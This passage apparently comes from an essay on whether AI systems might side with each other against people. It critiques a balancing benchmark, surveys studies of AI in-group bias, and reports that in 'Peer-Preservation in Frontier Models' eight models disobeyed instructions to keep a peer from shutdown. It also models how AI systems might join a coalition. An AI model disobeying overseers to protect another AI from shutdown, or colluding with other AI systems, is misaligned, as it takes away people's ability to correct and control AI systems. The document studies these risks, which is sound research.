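Every model recommended balancing most often, at similar rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the least inclined to recommend it to China, Russia and the United Kingdom, and recommended buck-passing more than the other models did. The researchers acknowledge that balancing was recommended most often partly because it was an option in every question. A model that answered at random would recommend balancing in about 50 of the 100 scenarios, bandwagoning in 18, power maximisation in 16 or 17 and buck-passing in 15 or 16. Looking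 at each pairing separately would be fairer, for instance by measuring how often a model chose bandwagoning in the 36 scenarios that offered it.

The definition of balancing matters here too. In one of the benchmark's published scenarios, a rising state challenges the world's dominant power, and a neighbour of the rising state must choose a side. The benchmark codes opposing the rising state as balancing. Under Waltz's definition, opposing it by joining the dominant power would be bandwagoning, because the dominant power's side is stronger. The two answers also begin with the words "Balance" and "Bandwagon," so a model could choose the one that textbooks treat as normal without weighing the situation.

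Even a perfect version of the test would show only what a model advises a government to do. The model is not the threatened party, gains nothing from its advice and will not have to keep a promise to an ally. Similarly, a historian who thinks Austria should have fought Napoleon in 1812 has not shown any willingness to fight. A model could also learn from books on international relations that states balance, and still not behave that way itself.

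### Whether models side with each other or with people

Several experiments examine the models' own choices. One of the earlier ones, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), asked models to choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products and academic papers. The models tended to prefer the model-written descriptions. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), detected no extra preference for a model's own writing. A shared taste in prose could disadvantage human writers in a market, but it is weak evidence that models would take risks for one another.

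In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, together with the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong one. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants, and 11.8% when they were labelled as humans. The difference between the human and unlabelled cases was not significant. The models therefore trusted other AI systems slightly more, but did not trust people significantly less.

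They followed rival models much less often. When a model was told its own family and that the majority belonged to another, it gave the majority's wrong answer only 6.9% of the time. The rate fell to 4.2% when the models were arbitrarily divided into blue and green groups and the majority had the opposite colour. Whether a model treated another company's system as part of its own group therefore depended on how the experimenters had drawn the groups. Most of these differences faded when the models reasoned step by step before answering, as a system deciding whether to join a coalition presumably would.

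Cassel and colleagues studied whether models act as if they care how other models fare. In one of their seven settings, two agents shared a computing queue, and one could give up some of its own jobs so that the other could make progress. In another, an agent could comfort a subordinate that had received abusive comments. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models of their own family, while Grok 4.3 showed less for its own. Averaged across the settings, a model's treatment of its own family and of others differed by at most 13 percentage points. The other agent's role also mattered. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5, agents comforted a subordinate 43% of the time but supported a struggling peer only 14%. The researchers note that nobody has established a link between this kind of consideration and collusion in current models.

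*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports the most worrying results. The experimenters told eight models about their past dealings with another model, which then faced shutdown. Nobody asked the models to protect it, yet all eight sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to keep it running, at rates of up to 99%. They did so more often for peers that had been cooperative, but also for some that had not.

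The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggested that the cause could be a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity." The two explanations lead to different forecasts, since a system averse to harming anyone has a reason to stay out of a coalition against humans. Later tests of four models replaced the threatened model with a human employee facing dismissal and found no significant difference in how far the models went to protect the human and the AI, which favours the general aversion. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that some critics doubt the original results reveal much about cooperation, because the models may have recognised that the situation was artificial.

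Loyalty to a group also seems easy to change. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents from 18 OpenAI and Claude models into small societies with arbitrary group labels to play ten rounds of a point-sharing game. Agents favoured their own group because they had seen its members favour one another. The favouritism almost disappeared when Chen scripted the earlier rounds so that members treated everyone equally, and it reversed when the script had them favour the other group. The stronger models also gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group when the two conflicted.

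If AI systems copy what they see others do, the first few decisions could matter more than any average rate. Suppose the five systems decide in turn. Each has a 20% chance of joining until one joins, and each system after that has a 60% chance. The probability that at least three join is then 31%, compared with 6% if every system's chance stayed at 20%. If the later systems instead see the early ones helping humans, the same tendency to imitate could keep them out of the coalition.
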